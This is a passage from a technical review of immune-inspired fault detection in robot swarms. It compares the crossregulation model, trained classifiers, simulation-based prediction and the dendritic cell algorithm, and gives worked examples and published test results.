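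In a second experiment, the rare objects were in the centre and the common ones in a ring around them. Agents that entered the ring had no regulatory cells suited to the common objects, and they destroyed them in all ten runs. When neighbouring agents exchanged half of their simulated T cells, nearly all the common objects survived, because newcomers received suitable regulatory cells from agents already in the ring.

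*Clonal Expansion without Self-replicating Entities* explored a design in which each agent acts as a single cell and recruits idle agents instead of dividing. The fault detectors all use a different design, in which each robot simulates a whole population of cells.

In *Abnormality Detection in Multiagent Systems Inspired by the Adaptive Immune System*, Tarapore, Christensen and colleagues (2013) replaced the objects with behaviour. Twenty simulated agents each observed their ten nearest neighbours and judged their behavioural signatures. They describe the result as a majority rule with "some margin of error". They also assume that the model runs properly on every agent, and warn that a disturbed copy might cause something like autoimmunity.

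For the 2015 version, Tarapore and colleagues replaced the step-by-step simulation of binding with a formula, which cut computation almost tenfold and let them test swarms of up to 100 robots. In the full model, a sudden large rise in antigen can dilute the regulatory cells and provoke an attack, while a slow rise to the same level leads to tolerance. The simplified model loses this distinction because it responds only to how common something is now. It therefore reacts faster, but it also treats a new behaviour as normal as soon as enough robots show it.

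Up to this point the agents had perfect information about their neighbours. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, adapted the detector to the noisy, short-range sensors of the e-puck, still in simulation. The robots now exchange observations and votes instead of T cells. The detector works in three phases: describing behaviour, classifying it, and agreeing on a verdict.

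### Six yes-or-no features

In the first phase, a robot reduces each neighbour's behaviour to six bits, which gives 64 possible signatures.

| Feature | Condition for a 1 |
|---|---|
| F1, near neighbours | At least one robot within 15 cm of it for more than half of the last 10 seconds |
| F2, farther neighbours | At least one robot 15 to 30 cm from it for more than half of the last 10 seconds |
| F3, movement | It covered more than 15% of the greatest distance possible in 10 seconds |
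| F4, turning | It turned while moving in more than 5% of observations |
| F5, turning in company | The same threshold, for turns with a robot within 30 cm |
| F6, turning alone | The same threshold, for turns with no robot within 30 cm |

The observer has to work these out from a sensor that gives only the range and bearing of robots up to a metre away. For F1 and F2 it needs the distance between two other robots, j and k, which it gets from the law of cosines:

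d_jk = √(d_j² + d_k² − 2 · d_j · d_k · cos(φ_j − φ_k)),

where d and φ are the range and bearing of each robot. If one robot is 40 cm away, another is 50 cm away, and their bearings differ by 15 degrees, they are about 15.4 cm apart. The simulated noise typically shifts a reading by about a centimetre, which is enough to move this pair into the nearer band. Requiring a neighbour to be there for more than half of the ten seconds smooths out such errors.

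For F3, the observer compares the neighbour's position at the start and end of the ten seconds and corrects for its own movement, which it estimates from its wheels. The robots have a top speed of 5 cm a second, and a neighbour has to cover 7.5 cm in that time to count as moving.

Turning is harder to observe from outside, so the observed robot measures its own change of heading and transmits it. The observer multiplies this figure by the distance it has seen the robot cover in five seconds, with both expressed as shares of their maximum, and records a turn if the product exceeds 0.10. Multiplying by distance prevents a robot that is stuck with its wheels slipping from counting as turning. But half of the signature still depends partly on the robot's own report, which a hijacked robot could falsify.

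To estimate how often a neighbour turns, the observer starts by treating every rate as equally likely. After D observations that include X turns, its estimate is (X + 1)/(D + 2). If the first observation is a turn, the estimate is two thirds instead of 100%. For a robot that never turns, the estimate is 1/(D + 2), which stays above the 5% threshold until the eighteenth observation. At ten observations a second, the observer therefore counts a newly met robot as turning for almost two seconds, whatever it does.

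The robots then send one another the signatures they have estimated. For each feature, a robot adopts the value given in most reports from the last ten seconds, counting each reporter once.

Tarapore and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that choosing features takes some knowledge of the task. The six features chosen in 2017 describe how a robot moves and how close it is to others, but not whether it is doing its job. For example, a robot that follows a corrupted map to the wrong place may have the same signature as one heading for the right place.

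### How similar signatures protect one another

In the second phase, each robot turns the signatures it has observed into simulated antigens, with more antigen-presenting cells for more common signatures. The T cells come in 64 clones, one for each possible signature. A clone binds its own signature most strongly and binds others more weakly as the number of differing features, called the Hamming distance (H), increases.

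The published formulas for this affinity do not agree. In the 2015 paper it is

θ = exp(−H/(c · l)),

where l is the number of features and c, set to 0.15, controls how readily clones bind signatures other than their own. The 2017 paper keeps the same c but prints exp(−H/c), without dividing by the length of the signature. For six features, the difference is large:

| Differing features | Affinity with length scaling (2015) | Affinity as printed in 2017 |
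|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.0000016 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.000000002 |

With the unscaled formula printed in the 2013 and 2017 papers, a clone would ignore practically every signature except its own. Probably either H is meant as a share of the features or the length was left out by mistake, because the tolerance of similar signatures that Tarapore and colleagues describe in 2015 depends on the scaling.

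The 2017 paper omits a second constant. The 2013 and 2015 versions set A to 0.002 times the number of neighbours with a given signature, but the 2017 paper sets A to the number itself. Taken literally, this means a single neighbour would produce a density of 1, hundreds of times the level at which tolerance becomes possible, so even a unique signature could be tolerated. The program presumably kept the scaling factor.

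The robot runs the model for 50 average cell lifetimes in every control cycle, which lasts a tenth of a second, so the populations have time to settle. For each signature j, it then adds up the effector and regulatory cells of all clones i, weighted by affinity:

E = Σ θ_ij · E_i and R = Σ θ_ij · R_i.

It tolerates the signature as normal if R is greater than E, and classifies it as abnormal if E is greater.

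With the 2015 settings, one neighbour produces a density of 0.002, which is too low for tolerance, and two produce 0.004, which is high enough. Tarapore and colleagues therefore state the detector's behaviour as a rule. A robot tolerates any signature that more than one neighbour shows. It also tolerates a signature that only one neighbour shows if that signature differs from one of the common ones in fewer than a third of the features, which means at most one of six.

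A programmer could write this rule directly, without simulating any cells. The 2015 paper compares the model with a plain threshold on the number of neighbours. The model's median performance was 3.1% higher with six features and up to 52.8% higher with fifteen, but the paper attributes this advantage to the model's allowance for similar signatures, which the plain threshold lacked. The comparison therefore does not show that the immune dynamics are needed.

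### One odd robot among nine

Suppose a robot in a moving cluster has nine neighbours. Eight have the signature 111110, which means they have robots near them and slightly farther away, they move, and they turn when other robots are around but not when alone. The ninth has the signature 110000. It also has robots at both distances, but it is standing still, perhaps because its motors have failed.

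The observer sets A to 0.016 for the common signature and 0.002 for the odd one. The signatures differ in three features, so the affinity between them is only 0.036, and the two clones hardly affect each other. Solving the 2015 equations for this case gives roughly these weighted totals:

| Signature | Neighbours | Regulatory cells, R | Effector cells, E | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111110 | 8 | 3.1 | 0.3 | Normal |
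| 110000 | 1 | 0.1 | 4.9 | Abnormal |

If the ninth robot had the signature 101110 instead, it would be moving and turning like the rest but would have no robot 15 to 30 cm away. Its signature would differ from theirs in one bit, giving an affinity of 0.33. The regulatory cells sustained by the eight common robots would bind the odd signature well enough to restrain its effectors, and the 2015 rule would classify the robot as normal. This tolerance matters because healthy robots doing the same task rarely all have the same signature at the same moment.

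In the 2017 detector, the observer collects verdicts on a neighbour for 90 control cycles, or nine seconds, and considers it abnormal only if most of those verdicts are abnormal. Tarapore and colleagues chose 90 as a compromise, since a longer period reduces false alarms but delays detection. They suggest a longer period where responding to a suspected fault takes a lot of resources, and a shorter one where an undetected fault could be catastrophic.

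The third phase takes one more second. Each robot sends its neighbours its votes on the signatures it has judged. A robot that receives more than five votes on a signature records the majority result for the robot concerned and passes it on, so the result spreads through the swarm. In the example, at least six of the robots that can see the motionless one must vote, but they need not all vote that it is abnormal, because the majority decides. At the end of the second, every robot clears its list and the process starts again, so a robot that recovers does not stay classed as abnormal.

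### When rare behaviour is healthy and common behaviour is not

The method assumes that a rare behaviour is probably a fault, but a lone scout is an exception. Suppose a robot leaves the cluster in the example and drives straight ahead to look for a new site. Its signature becomes 001000, which differs from the common one in four features, so any robot that can see it should classify it as abnormal. Once it is more than a metre from all the others, no robot can observe it and the swarm reaches no verdict. At 5 cm a second, however, it takes 14 seconds to get from 30 cm to a metre away, which may be long enough for a round of voting.

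Something similar happened in the 2013 simulations. In one run, eighteen healthy agents gathered in a large cluster and the other two formed a small one. The agents in the large cluster classified the pair as abnormal because they had fewer neighbours. The rule that two matching robots are enough did not protect the pair, probably because each agent observed only its ten nearest neighbours and many in the large cluster saw at most one of the two. In another run, an agent that was slow to find the flock was also classified as abnormal.

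Tarapore and colleagues reply that these agents were behaving abnormally compared with the rest, although nothing was wrong with them, and that abnormality is different from a fault. They suggest a second stage in which suspects undergo application-specific tests. This is sensible, but someone then has to specify in advance what a healthy robot should be able to do, and one of the method's main attractions was that it avoided such specifications.

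The model can treat two behaviours as normal at once, even when neither has a majority. If five of a robot's ten neighbours are searching and five are gathering, each group produces a density of 0.01, well above the level needed for tolerance, so the robot tolerates both signatures. Tolerance depends on the number of neighbours with a signature, whatever their share of the swarm. This lets a swarm divide its labour, as long as the groups mix. If they separate, a robot deep inside one group may see a single member of the other and classify it as abnormal.

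The detector has the same weakness at the start of a gradual change of task, because the first robot to switch is the only one doing the new task. Tarapore and colleagues warned in 2015 that their detector might not suit changes that spread slowly through a swarm, so the 2017 trials included both gradual and sudden switches.

The premise also fails when several robots have the same fault, because the detector can then treat the fault as normal. In 2015 work by Tarapore and colleagues, the detector classed a robot as abnormal when it stopped while the others gathered, but tolerated all twenty robots when they stopped together. The researchers present this as a success, since a swarm may stop for good reason. But the detector would also tolerate the robots if they had stopped because all their motors had failed.

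A fault can pass as normal without affecting most of the swarm. Under the 2015 rule, two neighbours with the same signature are enough for tolerance, so two robots with dead motors, standing close together, could make each other look normal. None of the detection trials in 2013, 2015 or 2017 would have revealed this, because each had only one misbehaving robot. Shared faults are quite likely in practice, since identical robots working in the same dust wear out in similar ways. If dust jams the wheels of every robot but one, the others will flag the robot that still drives, because its behaviour is now rare.

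## What the majority-based detector caught and missed

Tarapore and colleagues tested the 2017 detector on a simulated swarm of 20 e-pucks with one randomly chosen faulty robot. The simulator, ARGoS, models the robots' physics and adds noise to their sensors and motors. The arena was three metres square, so a robot that could sense others up to a metre away usually saw only part of the swarm.

### Seven faults and five tasks

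In four of the five tasks, every healthy robot followed the same rules throughout. The robots gathered in a cluster (aggregation), spread out (dispersion), moved together as a flock, or drove towards a fixed beacon (homing). The fifth task, foraging, combined several behaviours. Robots left a nest to search for a resource site, and the robot that found it stopped there and signalled to the others. Those within range drove to the signal, stood still while they collected a load, and carried it to the nest. On average, a robot spent 64% of its time searching, 28% returning to the nest, 6% signalling and 2% collecting.

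Three of the seven faults stopped the left wheel, the right wheel or both. Another three affected the four front proximity sensors, which detect obstacles up to 10 cm away. These sensors reported nothing, as if disconnected; a permanent obstacle, as if covered in dust; or random values. The last fault added 75 to 100 cm to every distance and a random angle to every bearing from the range-and-bearing sensor, which a robot uses to locate its neighbours.

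Tarapore and colleagues ran each of the 35 combinations of fault and task 20 times, for 600 seconds a run. They measured the share of that time in which the swarm identified the faulty robot by majority verdict.

| Fault | Four uniform tasks (mean ± standard deviation) | Foraging (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| One or both wheels stopped; proximity sensors stuck at maximum or random | 0.89 ± 0.14 | 0.84 ± 0.13 (average includes dead proximity sensors) |
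| Proximity sensors dead | 0.55 ± 0.36 | Included in the figure above |
| Range-and-bearing sensor offset | 0.32 ± 0.41 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |

Detection delay probably explains much of the gap between 0.89 and 1. In a related test, the swarm took about 51 seconds to first identify the faulty robot. If the fault was there from the start, that delay alone would be 9% of a run.

Averaged over all seven faults, the swarm identified the faulty robot about 76% of the time in the uniform tasks and 72% in foraging. Tarapore and colleagues say the swarm detects almost all the faults, which is fair for wheel faults but not for the seven faults as a whole.

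The averages also don't show how much the results varied between runs. For the offset range-and-bearing sensor, the mean share was 0.32 and the standard deviation was 0.41, close to the maximum of 0.47 possible with that mean. So the swarm must have identified the robot nearly all the time in some runs and almost never in others.

### Why some faults went unnoticed

Sometimes the robot was not using the broken part, as with the range-and-bearing sensor in dispersion. The foraging robots spent 92% of their time searching or returning to the nest, and they did not use that sensor during either activity, which explains the score of 0.01.

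A fault that does not change a robot's behaviour does no harm for the moment, and it may become detectable once the swarm takes up a task that needs the faulty part. This justifies the detector's misses in dispersion, but less so in foraging. A forager that cannot locate a signalling robot has to find the resource site by itself, so the swarm loses most of the benefit of signalling to it. To its neighbours, it looks like a healthy robot that is still searching.

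In other cases the neighbours made up for the fault. A robot with dead proximity sensors cannot tell when it is about to hit something, but it can still use its range-and-bearing sensor to join a cluster or a flock. The healthy robots there moved out of its way, so it didn't stand out by colliding with them. The swarm did identify such a robot when it got stuck against a wall away from the cluster. Flocking also hid the offset range-and-bearing sensor, because the flock was large enough that a robot heading only roughly towards it could keep up, at about 15 cm from its nearest neighbour.

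Tarapore and colleagues suggest catching these compensated faults by having each robot compute its own behavioural signature and compare it with the one its neighbours report. But the six features depend on robot positions and wheel movement, so a robot whose proximity sensors alone had failed would probably compute the same signature that its neighbours report. To detect that failure, the self-check would need at least one feature that used the proximity sensors.

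The remaining misses came from the starting positions of the robots and the beacon. When the homing beacon was close to a wall, some healthy robots kept moving in and out of its range instead of settling around it. A robot with an offset range-and-bearing sensor moved in much the same way, so the swarm accepted it as normal. The 2015 version of the detector had a similar weakness. It almost never caught a robot that could only drive in a straight line while the others were flocking, as Graham Miller and Gandhi (2019) point out in *A survey of modern exogenous fault detection and diagnosis methods*.

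### Healthy swarms and changing tasks

Tarapore and colleagues also ran each task 20 times with no faulty robot. The swarm correctly treated its members as normal 99% of the time in aggregation and flocking, 98% in dispersion and foraging, and 97% in homing. These are averages over all 20 robots. At an error rate of 1% to 3%, the more healthy robots a swarm has, the more will be wrongly flagged as faulty.

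The errors were sometimes concentrated in a few robots. In two of the flocking runs, between one and five robots wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before they met the flock, while all the others had joined within 30 seconds. The swarm flagged the latecomers even though, like the slow agent in the 2013 simulations, they had no fault.

To test whether the method adapts to changes in normal behaviour, Tarapore and colleagues had healthy swarms do one task for 500 seconds, switch to another during the next 500, and return to the first for the last 500. The robots switched either all at once or one by one at intervals of 12.5 or 25 seconds. The researchers tested three pairs of tasks: aggregation and dispersion, dispersion and flocking, and flocking and homing. On average, false positives took up no more than 1% of the time, and the pace of the switch made no significant difference.

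This only partly answers the earlier worry about gradual changes. At the slowest pace, the first robot to switch is the only one doing the new task for 25 seconds, and the last to switch is the only one doing the old task for about as long. If the swarm flagged both robots throughout those periods, in both directions, the false accusations would total 100 seconds out of 30,000 robot-seconds (20 robots for 1,500 seconds each), or about 0.3%. An average of 1% therefore rules out widespread false alarms across the swarm, but the first robots to change could still be wrongly flagged.

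A second test changed the surroundings instead of the instructions. A swarm foraged in three stages of 1,000 seconds each, first with a resource site at least two metres from the nest, then with no site, and finally with a site four times as large and within 10 cm of the nest. When the first site disappeared, the number of searching robots rose by 82% and the number carrying loads home fell by 89%. False positives averaged no more than 1% in each stage. They rose to 3% in the 140 seconds after the site disappeared, probably because the last few robots carrying loads home had become unusual. After the large site appeared, false positives were about 0.1%.

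All the robots in these tests of changing behaviour were healthy, so the 2017 results show that the detector avoids false alarms while a swarm adapts, but not whether it can detect a faulty robot at the same time.

### Unsynchronised clocks and physical robots

In the main trials, all the robots ran their ten-second detection cycles in step, but real robots have separate clocks that drift apart. In a preliminary test, Tarapore and colleagues shifted each robot's clock by a random amount, on average five seconds with a standard deviation of 2.5. The swarm found the faulty robot in 80% of runs, compared with 90% when the clocks agreed, and the mean time to detection rose from 51 seconds to 127. Detection probably slowed because the robots vote during only one second in every ten. If their clocks differ, their votes arrive at different times, and a robot takes longer to collect the six it needs.

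At the simulated top speed of 5 cm a second, a robot can cover more than six metres, twice the width of the arena, in 127 seconds. Tarapore and colleagues note that only robots near one another need to agree on the time, and that swarms can already synchronise themselves by imitating fireflies. They did not test larger clock errors.

Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen gave the high cost of e-pucks as their main reason for working in simulation in 2017. In *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (2019), they tested the detector on seven mobile robots, using three common swarm tasks and several kinds of sensor and actuator fault. They report that the robots reliably detected hardware faults in one another, even when the swarm changed its behaviour during operation. This partly fills the gap left by the 2017 tests of behaviour change.

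It also puts the method ahead of most rival methods, which have run only in simulation. But seven robots is a very small swarm for a detector that compares each robot with the others. If the 2017 rule of more than five votes still applied, nearly every robot would have had to take part in each decision. The robots in such a small group can also all stay within sensing range of one another, so they hardly test what happens when robots scatter and each senses only a few others.

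### Replacing the immune model with ordinary classifiers

The crossregulation model is only the detector's middle step, between describing behaviour and voting. Carminati and colleagues kept the other steps and replaced the simulated T cells with two standard machine learning methods. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the robot is faulty. Gradient boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A robot counts as faulty if the probability exceeds one half.

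They tried two ways of describing behaviour. One used the same six yes-or-no features as before. The other used five numbers:

- the speed of the left wheel
- the speed of the right wheel
- the distance to the robot's nearest neighbour
- the average distance to its neighbours
- the distance it had travelled in the last ten seconds

The observed robot reports its own wheel speeds, and its neighbours work out the other features. To judge a neighbour, a robot needs ten successive sets of these features within one second, so that the classifier can also use how the behaviour changes over time.

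Both kinds of classifier must learn from labelled examples. Carminati and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew which robots were faulty, recorded 20 seconds of observations from each, and trained a separate classifier for each task and each set of features. When several classifiers did equally well, they chose the simplest. They chose logistic regression in four of the eight cases, and the largest model had 14 trees, each four decisions deep. Evaluating a model of that size takes a robot far less arithmetic than simulating the growth of competing cell populations ten times a second.

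They then repeated the four uniform tasks with the same seven faults and one faulty robot among 20, and compared the results with those of 2017. They scored each method with an F-score that gives recall more weight than precision. The learned classifiers did significantly better than the immune model in 17 of the 28 combinations of task and fault with yes-or-no features, and in 20 with numerical features.

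The two studies are not perfectly comparable. Carminati and colleagues left out the first 45 seconds of each run to reduce the effect of random starting positions, a known cause of misses, while the 2017 study describes its results as covering all 600 seconds. The 2017 paper also describes dispersion as robots moving away from the centre of their neighbours, while the 2024 paper describes it as random wandering. These differences could explain some of the narrower wins, but probably not most of the 20 wins.

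Some of the improvement came from better features. In aggregation, a robot with dead proximity sensors bumps into others, while healthy robots keep a small distance. The first yes-or-no feature records only whether another robot is within 15 cm, which is true in both cases, so no classifier could use it to tell faulty robots from healthy ones. The numerical distance to the nearest neighbour separates them, and the classifier that used it did significantly better than both methods that relied on the yes-or-no features. Numerical features also helped with wheel faults in aggregation, where the classifier using them was nearly perfect, while the learned classifier with yes-or-no features scored below 0.2 in some runs.

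Every method failed on three combinations of fault and behaviour: the offset range-and-bearing sensor in dispersion and in homing, and dead proximity sensors in flocking. In dispersion, the robots were again not using the sensor. In homing, the faulty robot's random course looked like that of a healthy robot that had not yet received the beacon's signal. Better classification will not help much in such cases. The robots would need other information, such as the result of a direct sensor test.

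In a test that the 2017 study had not attempted, Carminati and colleagues made each robot faulty with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and gave each faulty robot one of the seven faults at random. The average score hardly depended on how many robots were faulty. A trained classifier should behave this way, because it has learned what faulty behaviour looks like, whether that behaviour is rare or common, whereas the crossregulation model accepts any behaviour that several neighbours share.

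The advantage is real, but the scores overstate it, because a high F-score is easier to achieve when faults are common. A detector that flagged every robot would score 0.36 if a tenth of the robots were faulty, and 0.98 if nine tenths were. A steady score across that range can therefore hide a decline in the detector's accuracy. The simulated faults also made voting easier. A corrupted range-and-bearing sensor disrupted a robot's task but not its observations of other robots, so most robots could still judge their neighbours competently even when most of the swarm was faulty.

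The case for the immune model is that it needs no labelled faults or training and can keep working when a swarm changes tasks. A classifier trained on aggregation has learned nothing about flocking, and Carminati and colleagues did not test theirs on a swarm that changed tasks or on any fault beyond the original seven. Engineers who can list the likely faults and reproduce them in controlled trials should probably prefer the trained classifiers. If they cannot foresee the faults or the tasks, comparing each robot with its neighbours is safer.

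Carminati and colleagues reply that the immune model also depends on expert knowledge, because someone has to choose its features, their thresholds and the parameters of the cell model. They are right, and the dead proximity sensors in aggregation show that a badly placed threshold can impair detection. However, the size of their own numerical features is a practical drawback. One set takes up at least 160 bits, while a message in the 2017 method has only 32, so the robots do not share and vote on their measurements before classifying them.

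Supervised classifiers differ from the crossregulation model both in using labels and in not simulating cells, so comparing them with the model cannot show whether the cells contribute anything. The most important test of the immune idea would compare the model with an ordinary method that also flags rare behaviour without labels and makes the same allowance for similar signatures. Carminati and colleagues did not include such a method, and the plain threshold in the 2015 study lacked that allowance.

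### Other ways to check a robot

The firefly-inspired detector by Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo requires much less of the robots. It needs no description of behaviour and no record of what is normal. All the robots flash their lights in step, and when one fails completely, it stops flashing and its neighbours notice. Graham Miller and Gandhi list this method among the very few that had been tried on a real swarm. However, it detects only complete failures. A robot whose motors had failed but whose lights still worked would keep flashing, and this kind of failure did the most harm in the anchoring experiments.

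Another option is to compare two sets of data about the same robot. Khadidos (2017), in *Exogenous Fault Detection And Recovery Solutions in Swarm Robotics*, studied how robots can find and repair failed neighbours. As Carminati and colleagues describe this approach, a robot compares the data it has collected about itself with the data a second robot has collected about it. If the two sets agree, both robots count as healthy. If they disagree, a third robot helps decide which of the two is at fault. This takes only three robots and does not depend on what the majority is doing, so a lone scout would pass as long as others could still see it. However, the third robot needs working sensors, and the method would miss any fault that leaves the two sets in agreement, such as dead motors in a robot that correctly reports standing still.

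#### Simulating what a healthy robot would do

A robot can also judge a neighbour by predicting what the neighbour should do. In *Run-time Detection of Faults in Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Millard, Timmis and Winfield proposed that each robot carry a copy of the others' control program and run it in a fast internal simulation. The observer starts the simulated robot at the real one's position, runs the simulation ahead, and later checks whether the real robot is near the predicted position. If a healthy robot would have stopped in the same situation, the simulated one stops too, so the observer raises no false alarm. Comparison with the majority cannot distinguish a justified stop from a fault when only one robot has reason to stop.

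The researchers began with the simpler problem of predicting the position of one real e-puck as it avoided the walls of a circular arena 80 cm across. An overhead camera system tracked the robot. They chose a fault that is hard to detect, a slightly slow left wheel that made the robot veer gently. They recorded 15 runs with the fault and 15 without it, all from the same starting point, and compared them with 100 simulated runs of a healthy robot. They classed a real robot as faulty if it was more than a set distance from the average predicted position.

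The simulation predicted the robot's movement well while it drove across open floor. After seven seconds, the slow wheel had taken the faulty robot far enough off course for the method to detect the fault in every run. At about nine seconds, the healthy robot came within range of the wall and turned. From then on, the simulation and the real robot increasingly differed because the simulated proximity sensors only roughly matched the real ones, and false positives began to rise.

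The researchers addressed this by regularly restarting the simulation from the robot's true position. Restarting every five seconds left too little time for the slow wheel's effect to show, and restarting every 15 seconds let too much drift build up. Restarting every ten seconds worked almost perfectly, provided the researchers smoothed the results over time and set the limit at 57 mm. They warn that another fault might need a different interval.

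Millard later extended the idea to a simulated swarm, in which each robot simulates its neighbours and compares their expected behaviour with what it observes. Prediction is harder in a swarm because a neighbour may be reacting to a third robot that the observer cannot see. The method also needs much more computing power than one that uses six yes-or-no features, which Graham Miller and Gandhi give as its main drawback. Because the observer has to know the neighbour's program, the method does not suit robots that learn or change their behaviour as they work.

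#### Comparing results instead of movements

In *Adaptive data-driven error detection in swarm robotics with statistical classifiers*, Lau, Bate and colleagues (2011) simulated ten robots that collected objects in an arena ten metres across and checked themselves for faults by comparing their work with their neighbours'. Every 250 seconds, each robot recorded the number of objects it had collected, the energy it had used and the distance it had travelled, and exchanged these figures with any robots within two metres. If its figures stood out from the others', it classified itself as faulty. A shortage of objects affects every robot, so comparison with neighbours should prevent the robots from misclassifying it as a fault.

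In each run, one robot developed a wheel fault that made it drive in circles, move at a reduced speed, or slow down gradually. Lau and colleagues compared four classical outlier tests with the receptor density algorithm, the immune-inspired method that estimates how common a measurement is. They ranked the methods by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines correct and incorrect classifications of both faulty and normal behavior into one number, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

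The receptor density algorithm ranked first for all three faults. This is the most direct evidence in this group of studies that an immune-inspired detector can beat ordinary statistics, but its immune-inspired design may not be the reason. Lau and colleagues suspect that the algorithm did well because it uses the frequency of values without assuming that they follow a bell curve, whereas two of the classical tests make that assumption. Standard density estimation has the same advantage, but the study did not include it in the comparison.

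The most useful improvement, unrelated to the choice of test, was to have each robot first compare its latest figures with its own recent history and consult its neighbours only if something looked odd. For a robot slowed to less than a third of its normal speed, this cut the median false positive rate from 5.6% to 0.3% when the supply of objects was steady, and from 9.3% to 1.6% when it varied. With a steady supply, a healthy robot typically broadcast at most once in a run, compared with 80 times before the change. The drawback is that if a robot overlooks a fault, the fault becomes part of the history it compares itself with. In 4 of the 20 runs, the robot went on to miss some of its own errors.

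Measuring robots' results reveals some faults that don't show in their movement. A forager that searches normally but can never find its way to a signalling robot should, over time, bring home less than the others. This approach is slower, since even an immediate detection takes up to 250 seconds, about five times as long as the 2017 detector needed. The comparison also works less well when the whole swarm is doing badly. When objects ran short, many healthy robots collected nothing either, and the methods missed the broken robot more often.

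## Damage as the signal: dendritic cells and containment

Negative selection and the crossregulation model both search for unusual behaviour, whereas the dendritic cell algorithm first detects signs of harm. It then identifies which possible causes were present at the time.

The idea comes from a dispute within immunology. In *Tolerance, Danger, and the Extended Family*, Matzinger (1994) argued that the immune system's main task is to detect danger, and that telling self from non-self is at most a means to that end. Healthy people carry antibodies against their own DNA, which is hard to explain if the body tolerates everything that belongs to it. The immune system also ignores many foreign materials, such as silicone, well-boiled bone fragments and at least some food.

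In Matzinger's model, a T cell needs two signals before it attacks. The first comes when its receptor binds an antigen, and a T cell that receives only this signal dies. The second must come from the cell that presents the antigen. Matzinger's favoured candidate for this role is the dendritic cell, which collects antigens in the tissues and carries them to the T cells. Cells that die from injury spill their contents, which act as danger signals and activate dendritic cells. Cells that die in the normal, planned way release calming signals instead.

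Applied to a swarm, this view leads to the opposite result from the crossregulation model in two cases. A lone scout is unusual but harmless, so a damage-based detector ignores it as long as nothing goes wrong around it. Two stranded robots that make each other look normal still hold up the swarm, and a detector that measures the delay can raise an alarm. But damage-based detectors react late, because they cannot respond to a fault such as a worn bearing until it starts to cause trouble.

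Immunologists disagree about what counts as danger. Pradeu and Cooper (2012), in *The danger theory*, object that Matzinger and her colleagues use "danger", "stress", "injury" and several other words interchangeably. Harmless food can provoke an immune response, and the theory becomes circular if it explains this by saying that the body mistakes the food for a danger. Pradeu and Cooper prefer the term "damage", which is easier to define and test. Engineers must likewise decide which sensor readings stand for danger before a program can measure it.

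### From signals to a score

In *Introducing Dendritic Cells as a Novel Immune-Inspired Algorithm for Anomaly Detection* (2005), Greensmith, Aickelin and Cayzer turned the behaviour of dendritic cells into a program. They describe a general version in *Detecting Danger* (2010). The program keeps a population of artificial cells that monitor the same surroundings. Its "antigens" are the names of suspects, such as robots' identity numbers, and it does not use the suspects' appearance or behaviour.

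1. The designer sorts the available measurements into three kinds of signal. A PAMP signal (named after molecular patterns that microbes carry and the body lacks) is strong evidence of trouble. A danger signal is weaker evidence of trouble, and a safe signal is evidence that all is well.
2. At each step, every cell reads the signals and stores the names of suspects that are present.
3. The cell adds weighted sums of the signals to three running totals, called costimulation, semi-mature and mature.
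4. When the costimulation total exceeds the cell's migration threshold, the cell stops sampling. Thresholds vary at random, typically by up to 50% either side of a middle value, so some cells sample for longer than others.
5. If the mature total is larger than the semi-mature one, the cell labels every suspect it has stored with a 1. Otherwise it labels them all with a 0. A fresh cell then takes its place.
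6. Each suspect's score is the share of its labels that are 1s.

Greensmith and colleagues based the ratios between the weights on laboratory measurements of real dendritic cells, though they regard the values as a guideline. If P, D and S are the strengths of the PAMP, danger and safe signals, and the PAMP weight is 2, each step adds the following amounts:

- costimulation: 2P + D + 3S
- semi-mature: S
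- mature: 2P + D − 3S

All three signals shorten the time a cell spends sampling, but the safe signal also counts against a finding of danger. A fourth, optional signal, inflammation, multiplies all the sums, so cells finish sampling sooner.

### An invented example

Suppose a robot watches three neighbours, A, B and C, for six seconds. P reflects nearby collisions, D reflects how much nearby robots have slowed down, and S reflects how steadily they are approaching their goal, each on a scale from 0 to 10. All the numbers are invented. The last column is the mature sum minus the semi-mature sum, so a cell labels its suspects with a 1 if these values total more than zero over its sampling time.

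| Second | Robots present | P | D | S | Costimulation | Mature minus semi-mature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 0 | 2 | 8 | 26 | −30 |
| 2 | A, B | 0 | 2 | 8 | 26 | −30 |
| 3 | B, C | 5 | 8 | 1 | 21 | 14 |
| 4 | C | 6 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | A, B | 0 | 2 | 8 | 26 | −30 |
| 6 | A, C | 0 | 2 | 8 | 26 | −30 |

The robot runs two cells and, when one finishes, replaces it with another of the same threshold. The quick cell has a threshold of 15 and finishes every second, while the slow one has a threshold of 40 and finishes every two seconds. Both give 1s for seconds 3 and 4 and 0s for the rest. A therefore scores 0 out of 8, B scores 2 out of 8 (0.25), and C scores 4 out of 6 (0.67). With an alarm threshold of 0.6, the robot flags only C. B was present for part of the trouble, but it was also present for enough quiet seconds to keep its score below the threshold.

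If the trouble had occurred only in second 4, the slow cell would have added −30 and 20 and labelled C as normal, leaving C with a score of 1 out of 6. Longer sampling filters out brief harm as well as brief noise.

The robot has not checked what C was doing. C may have caused the collisions or come to help. A rescue robot would spend much of its time near trouble, so doing its job well could give it a high score.

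### The algorithm on robots

*Immuno-inspired robotic applications* (2012), a review, found very few published robot applications that used danger theory. The best documented is in *The Application of a Dendritic Cell Algorithm to a Robotic Classifier* (2007), by Oates, Greensmith and colleagues, who had robotic security guards in mind. They put the algorithm on a Pioneer 3DX, a wheeled research robot, and let it wander around a pen containing two pink cylinders. The cylinder taller than 330 millimetres counted as normal, and the shorter one counted as an anomaly.

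The PAMP signal came from the camera and grew with the area of pink in view. The danger signal came from sonar, which detected both cylinders. The safe signal came from a laser scanner, which detected only the tall cylinder because its beam passed over the short one, so the safe signal cancelled the alarm near the tall cylinder. Each suspect was a place, and its name stood for a 300-millimetre square of floor and a 30-degree range of headings. The robot added between 2 and 102 copies of the name at a time, with more copies when it moved more slowly.

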